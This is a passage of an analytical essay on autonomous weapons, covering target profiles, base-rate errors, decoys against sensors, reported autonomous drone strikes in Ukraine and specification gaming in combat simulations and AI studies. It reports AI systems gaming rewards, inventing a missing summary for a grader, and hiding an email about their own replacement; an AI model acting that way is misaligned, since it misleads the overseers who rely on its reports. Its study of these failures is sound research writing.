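The Harpy, an Israeli munition for attacking air defences, has a fairly narrow target profile. Its receiver measures properties of a radar signal such as frequency, pulse length and the interval between pulses. These properties differ between radar models, so a signal that matches a listed model probably comes from a radar of that model.

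The operator wants to hit only enemy air-defence radars that the law allows them to attack, but the signal doesn't show who owns a radar. Russia and Ukraine both use the Soviet-designed S-300 missile system, for example, so its radar signature fits equipment on both sides, and only the search area can separate them. The signal also doesn't show what is near the radar. If a crew parks its radar beside a hospital, the readings stay the same, but the expected harm to patients may make the attack unlawful. Some countries also use the same long-range radars to watch for enemy aircraft and to direct civilian flights.

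Even so, a radar signature is one of the better proxies for a lawful target. Civilians rarely own anything that transmits like a missile battery's radar, and the battery's crew can't use that radar without giving off the signal.

### Magnetic fields and sound

A modern sea mine can detect a ship without touching it. A steel hull distorts the earth's magnetic field, propellers and engines make noise, and a moving hull changes the water pressure beneath it. An *influence mine* measures one or more of these effects and explodes when the readings fit a ship of roughly the intended kind.

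The readings stand in for an enemy warship, or a ship carrying supplies for the war. But a ferry or a neutral tanker may have as much steel and as loud an engine as a naval vessel, and no mine can detect the markings on a hospital ship. The *Britannic*, a British hospital ship, sank in the Aegean in 1916 after hitting a German mine, and 30 people died. That mine exploded on contact, but a magnetic mine would not have detected the ship's red crosses either. The profile also misses some real targets, because navies build minehunters from plastic or wood to reduce their magnetic effect.

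A target profile based on sound can be much narrower. The American CAPTOR mine of the Cold War held a torpedo and used sound to tell submarines from surface ships. Article 36 imagines a system that recognizes the sounds of individual enemy ships, and notes that few if any other objects would match. But someone would have to record each ship first.

### Heat and shape

*Sensor-fuzed munitions* attack armoured vehicles from above. The BONUS artillery shell, which Swedish and French companies developed, releases two smaller munitions over the target area. Each one spins as it falls, so its sensors sweep the ground in a spiral. Infrared sensors measure heat, and a laser measures height. If the readings match a vehicle, the munition fires a metal slug through the roof.

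Heat, size and height together stand in for an armoured vehicle that the enemy is using. A civilian truck with a warm engine and similar dimensions may also fit the profile, depending on how narrow it is. A tank whose crew has climbed out to surrender still fits until its engine cools.

Article 36 considers a cruder weapon that responds to the engine heat of vehicles in general. If it makes a single attack, its chance of hitting something military depends on how many civilian vehicles are nearby. If there are three tanks and nine civilian trucks in the area and the weapon is equally likely to hit any of them, it has a one in four chance of hitting a tank, and a more sensitive heat sensor would not improve the odds. The paper also warns against testing such a weapon only on armoured vehicles and then telling commanders that it targets armoured vehicles. Such a test would not show what else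 the weapon responds to.

One proposed fix is to add conditions that block an attack, so that the profile has the form "x, unless y or z is nearby". For instance, a weapon could attack a vehicle-shaped heat source unless a medical emblem is next to it. Article 36 objects that the law already presumes an object is civilian unless there is evidence otherwise, so a list of protected signs would shift the burden onto civilians to identify themselves. It also warns that the emblem may lose its standing once people know that a red cross stops certain weapons, presumably because soldiers would be tempted to paint it on their own vehicles.

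### Learned image recognition

In the first three families, engineers choose which sensor readings identify a target. For learned image recognition, they instead collect labelled pictures and train a network to give high scores to pictures of targets and low scores to the others. The target profile is then the set of all images that score above a threshold.

The score stands in for "this is an enemy tank", but the network may have learned some other pattern in the pictures. If most of the tanks in the training set stood on mud and most of the trucks on asphalt, the network could do well in training by recognizing mud, and would then flag a farmer's truck in a wet field. Article 36 points out that people may be unable to identify the features behind a learned profile, and that the objects it flags by mistake may not look like targets to a human. That makes it hard to tell a commander what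 the weapon might hit.

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a report by Arthur Holland Michel for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes predictability from understandability. Engineers may be able to predict from thousands of trials that a recognizer will be right 95 percent of the time without understanding why it is wrong the rest of the time. Conversely, a mine's pressure plate is easy to understand, but nobody can predict who will step on it.

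According to UNIDIR (2021), the data a system collects in the field must be complete, relevant, accurate and aligned with the data its makers used in development and testing. War makes all four difficult because smoke and damage change how things look and the enemy interferes on purpose. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, concludes that autonomous systems will inevitably fail in ways that are impossible to anticipate. Developers can get a good estimate of a recognizer's error rate under test conditions, but they can't use the test to list the objects that will cause errors elsewhere.

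A recognizer that kept learning after launch would be even harder to assess, because its profile could change after the commander had approved it. The Homeland Security Newswire opinion piece *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* argues that certification loses much of its value for such a weapon, but says the recent cases in Ukraine do not involve one.

The best-known reports of a learned profile for people concern Lavender, a program of the Israeli army. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, writing for +972 Magazine and Local Call and citing six intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had scored most people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and had marked as many as 37,000. The officers said a sample check had found errors in about 10 percent of cases, and that staff often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that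 the person was a man. The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. On either account Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because people ordered the strikes. Outsiders cannot examine the software or the sample check.

General-purpose image models are a poor substitute for a dedicated recognizer. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that models from several companies often labelled civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers as military targets, and that Anthropic's did worst, in simplified trials that the evaluator Vals published in November 2026.

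### One military vehicle in fifty

A recognizer can do well in tests and still be wrong about most of the things it flags. Suppose it detects 95 percent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 percent of civilian ones, and that one vehicle in fifty on a certain road is military. Of every 1,000 vehicles, it would flag 19 of the 20 military ones and 49 of the 980 civilian ones. A drone that attacked every flagged vehicle would hit a civilian one in 49 of 68 attacks, or about 72 percent of the time.

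In general, if s is the share of military vehicles that the recognizer detects, f the share of civilian vehicles that it wrongly flags, and b the share of all vehicles that are military, then

share of alarms that are correct = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b)).

The table keeps s at 95 percent and f at 5 percent and changes only the traffic.

| Military share of traffic | Military vehicles flagged, per 1,000 vehicles | Civilian vehicles flagged, per 1,000 vehicles | Alarms that are correct |
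|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 1 in 50 | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 1 in 500 | 1.9 | 49.9 | 4% |

Engineers often test on roughly equal numbers of targets and non-targets, as in the first row. They could truthfully report that 95 percent of the alarms were correct, but that figure would badly mislead a commander who used the weapon on the road in the third row.

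Detecting more of the military vehicles barely helps. With a perfect s, 20 of 69 alarms would be correct, or 29 percent. For nine in ten alarms to be correct, the engineers would have to cut false alarms from 5 percent to about 0.2 percent. Requiring two sensors to agree would come close if the sensors made their mistakes independently. About 18 military vehicles and 2.5 civilian ones would then pass both, and 88 percent of the alarms would be correct. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a civilian truck of the same model as an army truck has the same shape and engine.

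The worst case is an area with no military vehicles, where every alarm is false. If a drone keeps searching until it flags something, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it attacks one of the first 50 civilian vehicles it sees is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. Loitering longer for a better target would raise that chance.

### Enemies who learn the signature

These calculations treat the error rates as fixed, but the enemy can change both of them by making other things look like targets or making targets look like something else. Sea mines are an early example. In November 1939 a German aircraft dropped a magnetic mine on mudflats at Shoeburyness, in England, and British naval officers took it apart. Once they knew what it measured, the navy fitted ships with electric cables that cancelled much of their magnetic field, and minesweepers towed cables that imitated a ship's field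 and set the mines off. Minelayers responded by adding counters, so that a mine exploded only after the first few ships had passed, and by using mines that exploded only when they detected several kinds of signal at once.

Yugoslav forces used many decoys in Kosovo in 1999. NATO's aircraft mostly flew above 15,000 feet to avoid anti-aircraft fire, which made targets hard to inspect. Newsweek's *The Kosovo Cover-Up* (Barry and Thomas, 2000) described fake guns made of black logs on old truck wheels, and a fake missile launcher covered in the metal-lined paper of milk cartons. NATO said after the war that it had hit 93 tanks, but Newsweek reported that an Air Force team on the ground had found only 14 destroyed tanks. The gap doesn't measure how well the decoys worked, since the Yugoslav army could have towed damaged tanks away, and the Pentagon disputed the article.

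The decoys in Kosovo fooled pilots and the people who studied their videos, not autonomous weapons. An infrared sensor might have screened out a cold log, but a small stove could have supplied the heat. A pilot who learns about the logs can look more carefully on the next flight, while a recognizer with a fixed profile keeps making the same mistake until engineers update it.

Yugoslav missile crews countered weapons that follow radar signals in a simpler way, by keeping their radars off most of the time. Benjamin Lambeth, a RAND analyst, found that NATO fired more than 700 radar-homing missiles but could confirm the destruction of only three of about 25 mobile SA-6 batteries. As with the Harpy, the attacker still partly succeeds when a radar stays off, because the battery has trouble aiming without it.

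A test with US Marines shows how easily people can avoid matching the profile a system has learned. Paul Scharre recounts it in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), as he heard it from Phil Root, an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers spent several days training a system to detect people while a group of Marines walked around it. Then eight Marines tried to reach the sensor undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and one held fir branches in front of him. The system detected none of the eight.

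The detector had learned what walking people look like, and a somersaulting person looks different. But the evidence is one official's recollection of a small trial, with no published data. A detector that caught three in ten such approaches would still miss eight in a row about 6 percent of the time, so the story shows that this detector was weak against these tricks, but not how weak.

Camouflage of this kind does nothing to protect civilians from a weapon that searches for targets. If the camouflage halves the detection rate on the road with one military vehicle in fifty, the recognizer flags 9.5 military vehicles instead of 19 but still flags 49 civilian ones. The share of alarms that are correct falls from 28 to 16 percent.

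### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier. According to Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres toward the front near Bakhmut in about ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which software searched a set area and attacked what it recognized. Nobody could watch the video or intervene. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed". Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards and found what he called "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

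The claim rests mostly on Kokhanovskyy's word. HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* reports that no recording of the strikes exists and that Kokhanovskyy, who supplied the technology, did not oversee the test. A military unit carried it out during a Ukrainian counterattack, when other weapons could also have killed the soldiers. The published accounts don't say what each of the ten drones hit. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) qualifies its assessment with "if true", which seems right. Still, the claim is more specific than the earlier suggestion by UN experts that a Turkish Kargu-2 drone may have attacked people autonomously in Libya, where nobody confirmed any deaths.

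The accounts also leave out which images the software was trained on. Kokhanovskyy's words suggest that it attacked any person or vehicle it found. If so, its target profile could not distinguish soldiers from civilians, or fit soldiers from wounded ones, and only the choice of area could make those distinctions. Article 36 argues that a weapon that targets people as such might be permissible under existing rules only where civilians have effectively been kept out, and that even there it could strike soldiers too badly wounded to fight.

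Kokhanovskyy described the test as a single trial that nobody expanded. The defence ministry requires a person to confirm the target in the final stage of an attack, but he said officials and companies were discussing whether to relax the rule. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, whose regiment had no part in the test, told New Scientist that his unit always keeps an operator involved.

### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

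On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarizes a New York Times investigation in which Ukrainian officials and forensic experts concluded that no operator had guided it. The drone, a cheap fixed-wing Molniya, was in a group of about six that carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Air-defence crews detected no radio signals from them. Inside, investigators found small Nvidia Jetson Orin computers holding unencrypted terrain images for navigation and code listing the kinds of object the software had learned to attack.

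According to the investigators' reconstruction, people programmed the drone to fly to the gas station, where it was to choose its own aiming point, such as a propane tank. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building on the way to the station, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

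The evidence for autonomy is stronger here than at Bakhmut, because there is hardware to examine and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own. But nearly all the evidence comes from one side in the war. The reporters saw two other drones from the attack that had failed to explode, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in their article. A missing antenna shows that nobody could have called the drone off, but it does not show whether the software had selected a target before the drone hit the wall. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* quotes Kateryna Bondar, of a Washington think tank, who called the attack the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with autonomous targeting.

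If the reconstruction is correct, a navigation error killed the three people, and the recognizer neither mistook them for a target nor gamed an objective. The more serious fault was in the profile. A propane tank is normally a civilian object and becomes a military objective only through its use, for example if an army draws fuel from it. Even if the recognizer found such tanks without error, the attacker could not learn from it whether a tank was in military use.

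Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, asks who intended the deaths and answers that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". This understates the operators' involvement. According to the investigators, they had also selected the gas station, and anyone who sends explosives to a gas station in a city can foresee that people may die there. The question of intent would have been harder to answer if the drone had flown around the city looking for tanks.

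Defenders have already begun changing how targets look to a weapon's sensors. Tom's Hardware reports that Zaporizhzhia, besides netting against drones, now has plastic sheeting propped at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. Nobody has published evidence of whether the sheeting works.

### Ranking targets by value

The drones in Ukraine apparently attacked things that matched a profile. In a Swedish trial in January 2026, a drone found several possible targets, ranked them by value and dropped an explosive on the highest-ranked, an armoured engineering vehicle, according to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. The drone came from BAE Systems Bofors and its software from Scaleout Systems. People had set the limits of the mission and pressed a button to start it. A pilot stood by with a working connection throughout but did not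 intervene.

Ranking brings back the problem of weights from the example of the six munitions, because someone has to specify how much each kind of target is worth. It also handles uncertainty differently from a confidence threshold. Suppose a drone detects a truck worth 1 point, identified with 95 percent confidence, and another object with a 40 percent estimated chance of being a missile launcher worth 50. A weapon that requires 95 percent confidence could attack only the truck. A weapon that multiplies value by confidence scores the truck at 0.95 and the other object at 20, so it attacks an object that is probably not a launcher. Designers can prevent this by requiring a minimum confidence before ranking targets. An enemy can draw the attack with one convincing decoy of the most valuable type, however many real trucks are nearby.

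TechRadar doesn't explain how Scaleout's software calculates value or whether it has such a minimum. The article mentions no decoys or civilian vehicles on the range, and BAE's account of the event leaves out the strike. The flight therefore shows that a small drone can detect, rank and hit a target by itself under favourable conditions, but it doesn't provide an error rate.

### Narrow signatures in cleared areas

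Many weapons with simple profiles have been in use for decades without causing much alarm. The Harpy has been in service since the 1990s, and the Phalanx gun for longer. Article 36, which wants new legal limits, concedes that certain anti-missile systems have not seemed excessively problematic, despite some incidents, and that the forces using them clearly value them.

Far from shipping lanes and air routes, almost nothing except a missile flies low and fast straight at a warship, which helps explain this record. If 99 of every 100 such objects were missiles, more than 99.9 percent of the alarms from even the mediocre recognizer in the road example would be correct. Ships and air-defence batteries also fire for short periods, usually with a crew nearby who can switch the weapon off. A good record under these conditions is a reason to trust the same weapon in the same conditions. However,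 several of these systems have rarely fired in combat, and Patriot missile batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

The area also has to stay clear for as long as the weapon is active. Suppose an armed mine has a one in a thousand chance each day of being set off by someone its owners did not mean to hit. The chance is about 3 percent over a month and about 97 percent over ten years. By then the fighting has ended and farmers have come back to the field, but the mine still has the same sensor and profile.

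## Simulation experiments: combat agents that exploit their scoring

The simulation in Hamilton's story never took place, but programs have won other simulated battles in ways nobody intended. A program in a simulator can test thousands of plans and keep those that score highest, including some its designers would have forbidden. A mine or a Harpy, by contrast, has no score to raise and attacks whatever fits its target profile.

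### Eurisko's fleets

The best-known early case is Eurisko, a program that the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat built to discover new rules of thumb by experiment. In 1981 he used it to enter a tournament of Trillion Credit Squadron, a science-fiction wargame in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of warships. Fleet design decided most battles. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) explains that each ship had about 50 design parameters and that a fleet could include up to 100 different ships, so no program could try every combination. The game's designers had run a computer model and concluded that about 20 huge ships would be best.

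Eurisko started from a fleet of that kind. It altered the design, simulated a battle between two versions, looked for differences that might explain the result and turned them into rules for the next design. The resulting fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons instead of a few big guns. In a typical tournament battle, Eurisko lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and its opponent lost about 5 out of 20. After four exchanges, Eurisko had 46 ships left and the opponent had one.

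Some of the design exploited quirks in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew cut the number of people aboard to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and carried 101, so the first such hit left 100 aboard, which was still enough to run the ship. The fleet also included a tiny, agile ship that ordinary warships could not hit. If Eurisko was losing, the rules allowed it to leave that ship alone in the front line, withdraw the others for repair and then restart the battle. When Lenat pointed this out to his opponent in the final, the opponent surrendered without fighting.

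The organizers changed the rules for 1982 and prohibited repairs, which made the unhittable ship nearly useless. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that they announced the final rules only about a week before the tournament. But Eurisko kept its more general lessons, such as choosing values that were nearly but not quite extreme, and it won again. This time most of its ships were very fast and had no armour. Lenat told Johnson that the organizers then threatened to discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, so he stayed away.

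In a popular version of the story, Eurisko's fleet sank its own damaged ships so that they wouldn't slow down the rest, but neither Lenat's paper nor Johnson's article mentions this. The tactic might have made sense for a fast fleet that could not repair its ships, but that doesn't show that anyone used it.

Whether Eurisko gamed its objective depends on whose objective is meant. The program did what Lenat wanted, which was to win the tournament, but the game's designers wanted a contest between plausible fleets, and their rules were misspecified for that purpose. Lenat called the discoveries "synergistic loopholes rather than genuine naval insights" and thought few of them would apply to real ships. A navy that used the game to plan its purchases might have based its crew sizes on the game's rule about powers of ten.

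Lenat also did much of the work. Each morning he removed rules that he considered invalid and rewarded ones he liked, and he credited himself with 60% of the win and the program with 40%. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, a sceptical post on the forum LessWrong, argues that even 40% probably overstates the program's share, because Lenat was promoting his software. The tournaments are therefore weak evidence of what a program would find without supervision. *Found*, a post on a retrocomputing forum, reports that the source code of Lenat's earlier program AM, and perhaps Eurisko's, has turned up in public archives, so someone may eventually be able to check.

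A less famous episode in Lenat's paper is a clearer case of gaming. Eurisko gave each of its rules a "worth", meant to reflect how useful the rule had been. One rule, H59, quickly reached 999, nearly the maximum. Lenat found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture, H59 listed itself as one of the discoverers, though it had discovered nothing. Safeguards were hard to write because Eurisko's rules could change any part of its code, including the safeguards. Lenat finally put a small part of the code where the rules could not modify it. A weapon that learned from its own record of kills would need a similar separation between the program that acts and the program that keeps the score.

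### Precautions in air-combat rewards

Much of the recent research on learned combat agents concerns air combat, including DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020. The agents often learn from a weighted sum,

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …,

where each r measures one thing, such as the distance to the opponent, and each w is a weight that the researchers choose. *BVR Sim* (2026), which describes an open air-combat simulator, includes terms for position, altitude, speed, missile launches, missile hits, evasion, survival and victory, among others. It also has a penalty for duplicate launches. Without one, an agent that earned points for launching could collect them by firing all its missiles at the same aircraft.

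The simulator can report each reward term separately, which helps researchers notice gaming. If an agent's total reward keeps rising while its reward for winning stays flat, the agent is probably collecting points for something other than winning.

Other designs rule out particular exploits. In *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024), a dogfighting agent loses points for being far from its opponent and for aiming away from it. It earns a final reward for shooting the opponent down with a missile, but not for ramming it. This exclusion matters because the distance penalty is smallest when the two aircraft collide.

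A reward consisting mostly of penalties can also lead an agent to end the fight early. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per second during a chase of up to 100 seconds, and a crash ends the trial. An agent that cannot catch its opponent loses 100 points by continuing, but only 10 by flying into the ground after 10 seconds. Continuing would score better only if designers deducted more than 90 points for the crash.

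*Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets the penalty for leaving the combat area high enough that an agent that destroys two opponents and then crosses the boundary still ends with a negative total. Adding opponents without checking the penalty could make leaving worthwhile again. If an agent gained 1 point per kill and lost 2.5 points for crossing the boundary, it would finish at −0.5 with two kills but at +0.5 with three.

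Chance can also make a reward misleading. Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues trained simulated pilots for use in exercises and found that the reward sometimes credited or punished them wrongly, because whether a missile hits is partly luck. Suppose one firing position gives a 30 percent chance of a kill and another gives 10 percent. If the agent tries each once, there is a 7 percent chance that the worse shot hits and the better one misses, which teaches the agent to prefer the worse position. They proposed a reward that takes the probability of a kill into account. The agent would then receive 0.3 for the first shot and 0.1 for the second every time. But the probability comes from a model of the missile, so the agent could learn to seek positions where that model overestimates the chance of a kill.

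Designers may have penalised ramming or leaving the area because they saw agents do it in training or because they anticipated it, so the penalty alone does not prove that an agent ever did either. In *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, a RAND study, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) also raise the subject in passing. They trained agents on highly simplified attacks on air defences, and the strike aircraft learned to work with jammers and decoys. They warn that reward functions can drastically change behaviour "in often unexpected ways" and must accurately capture risk and intent.

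### Stalling and leaving the fight

Fewer clear accounts describe an exploit that an agent actually learned. In one, researchers trained three agents to reach a goal while staying hidden. The trial ended when all three were close to the goal. To stop early arrivals from wandering off, the researchers rewarded agents for staying on the goal until the others came. One agent then learned to walk in the opposite direction, which kept the trial from ending and let the other two keep collecting rewards.

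Suppose a trial lasts at most 200 steps, each agent on the goal earns the team 1 point per step, and all three could arrive by step 50, ending the trial. If one agent stays away, the other two earn 300 points over the remaining 150 steps. The researchers fixed the problem by making the reward for finishing always higher than the reward for stalling. In this example, the finishing reward would have to exceed 300 points, or 700 if they later allowed 400 steps per trial.

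An agent could also raise its score by letting another program fight for it. Suppose a learned agent controls its units only inside one area, and a scripted program takes over any unit that leaves. If the scripted program fights better, the agent scores higher by walking its units out of the area. The score would then measure how well the scripted program fought, and a real unit that left its controller's reach might have no other program to take over. Run-time assurance on a real aircraft creates a similar risk, because an agent trained alongside it could learn to rely on it for rescue instead of avoiding danger.

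### Gaming as agents improve

Outside combat, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable agents game their rewards more. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, they varied the size of the agents' networks and the length of their training, among other things, in four simulated environments. In one, the agent controlled some of the cars where a ramp joined a motorway. The aim was to keep everyone's journey short, but the agent was rewarded for average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, while larger ones learned to hold cars on the ramp so that the motorway traffic kept moving fast.

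In some cases, the true reward dropped sharply once agents reached a certain level of capability, while the proxy reward continued to rise. Testing a small agent may therefore provide little evidence of how a larger successor trained on the same reward will behave.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests reasoning models in eight settings where a model could score highly by doing something unintended. Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. In one setting, a model records confirmed sales but can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale. In another, it must complete a set of tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty, and the grader checks only that every answer exists and has the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grading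 code and then invented a summary of the missing article.

Every leading model they tested gamed at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least. They also compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning. The rate of gaming rose by between 32 and 170 percent, so a rate of 10 percent would rise to between 13 and 27 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in coding settings and 43 percent in the others. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because before this training some models could not get far enough in the harder tasks to game them.

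Telling a model not to use a particular exploit, or letting it give up on an impossible task, substantially reduced gaming but did not eliminate it. Models gamed slightly more often overall when they could reason more, though each model gamed less in at least one setting.

The leading models in the study date from 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones, so current rates may be higher or lower. None of the settings involves combat, but logging an invalid sale to meet a quota is much like reporting invented kills to meet one. A language model that both planned strikes and reported their results would have the same opportunity to misreport.

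One setting separates gaming from ordinary error. A model sorts a user's email and decides which messages the user should read. In one version, a colleague emails to recommend a better email assistant, which would replace the model. In the other, the colleague recommends a better assistant for Slack, a workplace chat program. The measured rate of gaming is how much more often the model hides the first message than the second, so a model that carelessly hides both equally often scores zero.

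### Language models that choose targets

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had general-purpose language models act for countries in simulated conflicts and choose what to attack. Across 90 simulations set in three regions, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 all chose civilian targets. The reported rates at which they broke the principle of distinction ranged from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90.

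The models also accepted more harm as the conflicts went on. Drinkall assigned simulated civilian casualties to the strikes, and the average rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

These results look more like poor judgement than gaming. Drinkall's assessment treated a high number of strikes on civilian objects as a bad result, so choosing such strikes did not improve a model's score. A model might have attacked civilian objects to help its country, to imitate accounts of past wars, or because it failed to identify a target as civilian. The totals alone do not show which of these explains the attacks.

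An experiment could test for gaming by running each conflict twice, once with points for every target destroyed and once with points for military targets only. If a model averaged five civilian strikes under the first rule and three under the second, the two extra strikes would be a response to the score, and the other three would have some other cause. It would also help to compare the model with a random player. If one in ten available actions were a civilian strike, a player that chose 30 actions at random would average three.

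The distinction matters because changing the score would remove only the two extra strikes. The other three might call for further training, a ban on certain targets or a decision not to use the model at all.

Drinkall's experiment shows that general-purpose models could differ almost fourfold in how often they chose civilian targets, which is a good reason to test any model before using it to propose strikes. Drinkall does not claim that the benchmark predicts how systems adapted for military use would behave, or that each decision had a single correct answer. All three models are also old by late-2026 standards.

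### How often an exploit would survive testing

A single run is enough to show that an exploit exists under a particular reward and simulator. To estimate how often exploits occur, a reader also needs to know how many agents researchers trained without finding one, and published work seldom includes that number.

Suppose 1,000 research projects each train a combat agent, and 50 of the agents learn an exploit. If researchers write up 40 of those 50 cases but only 95 of the other 950, gaming appears in 40 of 135 published accounts, or about 30 percent, when the true rate is 5 percent. Dharna and colleagues selected the 26 anecdotes in their collection because the behaviour was surprising, and they do not try to estimate a rate.

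Unpublished exploits bias the record the other way. Dharna and colleagues point out that researchers often share such stories informally instead of documenting them, and 16 of their 26 cases had not been documented before. A company that finds an embarrassing flaw in a weapon has even less reason to publish it, and may not be allowed to. The public record therefore can't show whether combat agents game their rewards more or less often than published cases suggest.

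Even if researchers knew how often agents exploit their scoring in training, they would not know how many exploits reach a finished weapon, because engineers test agents and repair them. Some exploits are easy to spot, such as an aircraft that flies into the ground, but rare ones are harder. If an agent games its score in one mission out of a hundred, there is about a 37 percent chance that it won't do so in any of 100 independent test missions. If the testers judge the agent only by its score, they may record the exploit as a success however many missions they run.

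Testing the agent in a second simulator would help catch exploits that depend on errors in the first. Eurisko's crews of 101 would have had no advantage in a game that removed a tenth of the crew with each hit. But the agent that walked away from the goal was exploiting the reward, and it could do the same in a perfectly realistic simulator. To catch that kind of exploit, testers need a measure of success that was not part of the training, such as how soon all three agents arrived.

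Simulators are difficult to check against real combat because there are so few real missions to compare them with. Zhang and colleagues note that, by the standards of machine learning, very few missions have been flown against air defences, and that virtually all of them succeeded. Engineers therefore have few real failures to help them judge whether a simulated tactic would fail in combat.

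## From simulation to flight: air combat agents since 2020

Engineers have moved some learned combat agents from simulators to a real fighter jet. A real jet has none of a simulator's bugs, but a crash can kill someone, so the engineers also removed most of the agents' freedom to behave in unusual ways. The work began with a simulated contest in 2020. The winning agent dominated it by flying at its opponents and shooting them from the front.

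### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials to find out whether a program could learn close-range air combat. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), who helped run the contest at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describe it in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. Eight teams entered: Aurora, EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. In the first two rounds, their programs fought agents that the laboratory had built. In the finals, from 18 to 20 August 2020, they also fought each other.

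The simulator pitted one F-16 against another and ran much faster than real time. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), Lockheed's account of its own entry, reports that each agent received its opponent's exact position, velocity, orientation and remaining health fifty times per simulated second, and set its own flight controls and throttle at the same rate.

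The guns fired no simulated bullets. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever it held the opponent within 1 degree of the line of its nose, at a distance *d* of 500 to 3,000 feet. The damage per second was

(3,000 − d) / 2,500,

which is 1 at 500 feet, 0.4 at 2,000 feet and 0 at 3,000 feet. At 2,000 feet, 1 degree is only about 35 feet to either side. An aircraft lost when its health ran out or when it dropped below 1,000 feet, and a fight that lasted 300 seconds was a draw.

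Heron beat Aurora 17–2 in its semifinal and Lockheed 16–4 in the final. Its agent then faced "Banger", a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, who flew wearing a virtual-reality headset. The agent won all five fights, usually with a quick kill at the merge, when the two aircraft first meet. In the fifth, Banger survived the early merges by manoeuvring hard out of the plane of the fight, but still lost. Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of that course 5–0.

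The conditions favoured the agents. DeMay and colleagues call the perfect information unrealistic. An Air Force weapons school graduate who co-hosted the event told Aviation Today (2020) that Heron's aiming was "superhuman", but that the simulation was very different from real F-16 training. GTRI, the Georgia Tech team, noted that fighter pilots don't typically train in virtual reality. Even Heron's representative, Bell, said the way the contest worked had put the human pilot at a disadvantage, according to Sandboxx's *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT*.

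### One team's reward, term by term

The contest's own score, damage dealt, is hard to learn from because an untrained agent almost never points its nose within 1 degree of an opponent. Lockheed's researchers therefore added intermediate rewards. They trained three separate policies and a selector that switched among them ten times a second. The "control zone" policy maneuvered to get behind the opponent and stay there, while two "shooter" policies, one aggressive and one conservative, focused on shooting.

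The table gives the terms of their rewards. Where a sign in the published formulas conflicts with the text, it follows the text.

| Term | Points | Control zone | Shooters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative position | From +1 directly behind the opponent and facing it, to −1 in front of its nose | Yes | No |
| Aim | From 0 facing the opponent, to −1 facing away | No | Yes |
| Closing in | Positive for approaching from behind, shrinking at short range | Yes | No |
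| Own shots | About +3 with the nose within 1 degree of the opponent, at roughly 1,000 to 2,900 feet | Yes | Yes |
| Opponent's shots | About −3 with the opponent's nose within 2 degrees of the agent, at roughly 400 to 4,100 feet | Yes | Yes |
| Low altitude | Down to −4, starting around 1,300 feet | Yes | Yes |
| Too close | Down to −2 within about 800 feet, only when behind the opponent | Yes | No |

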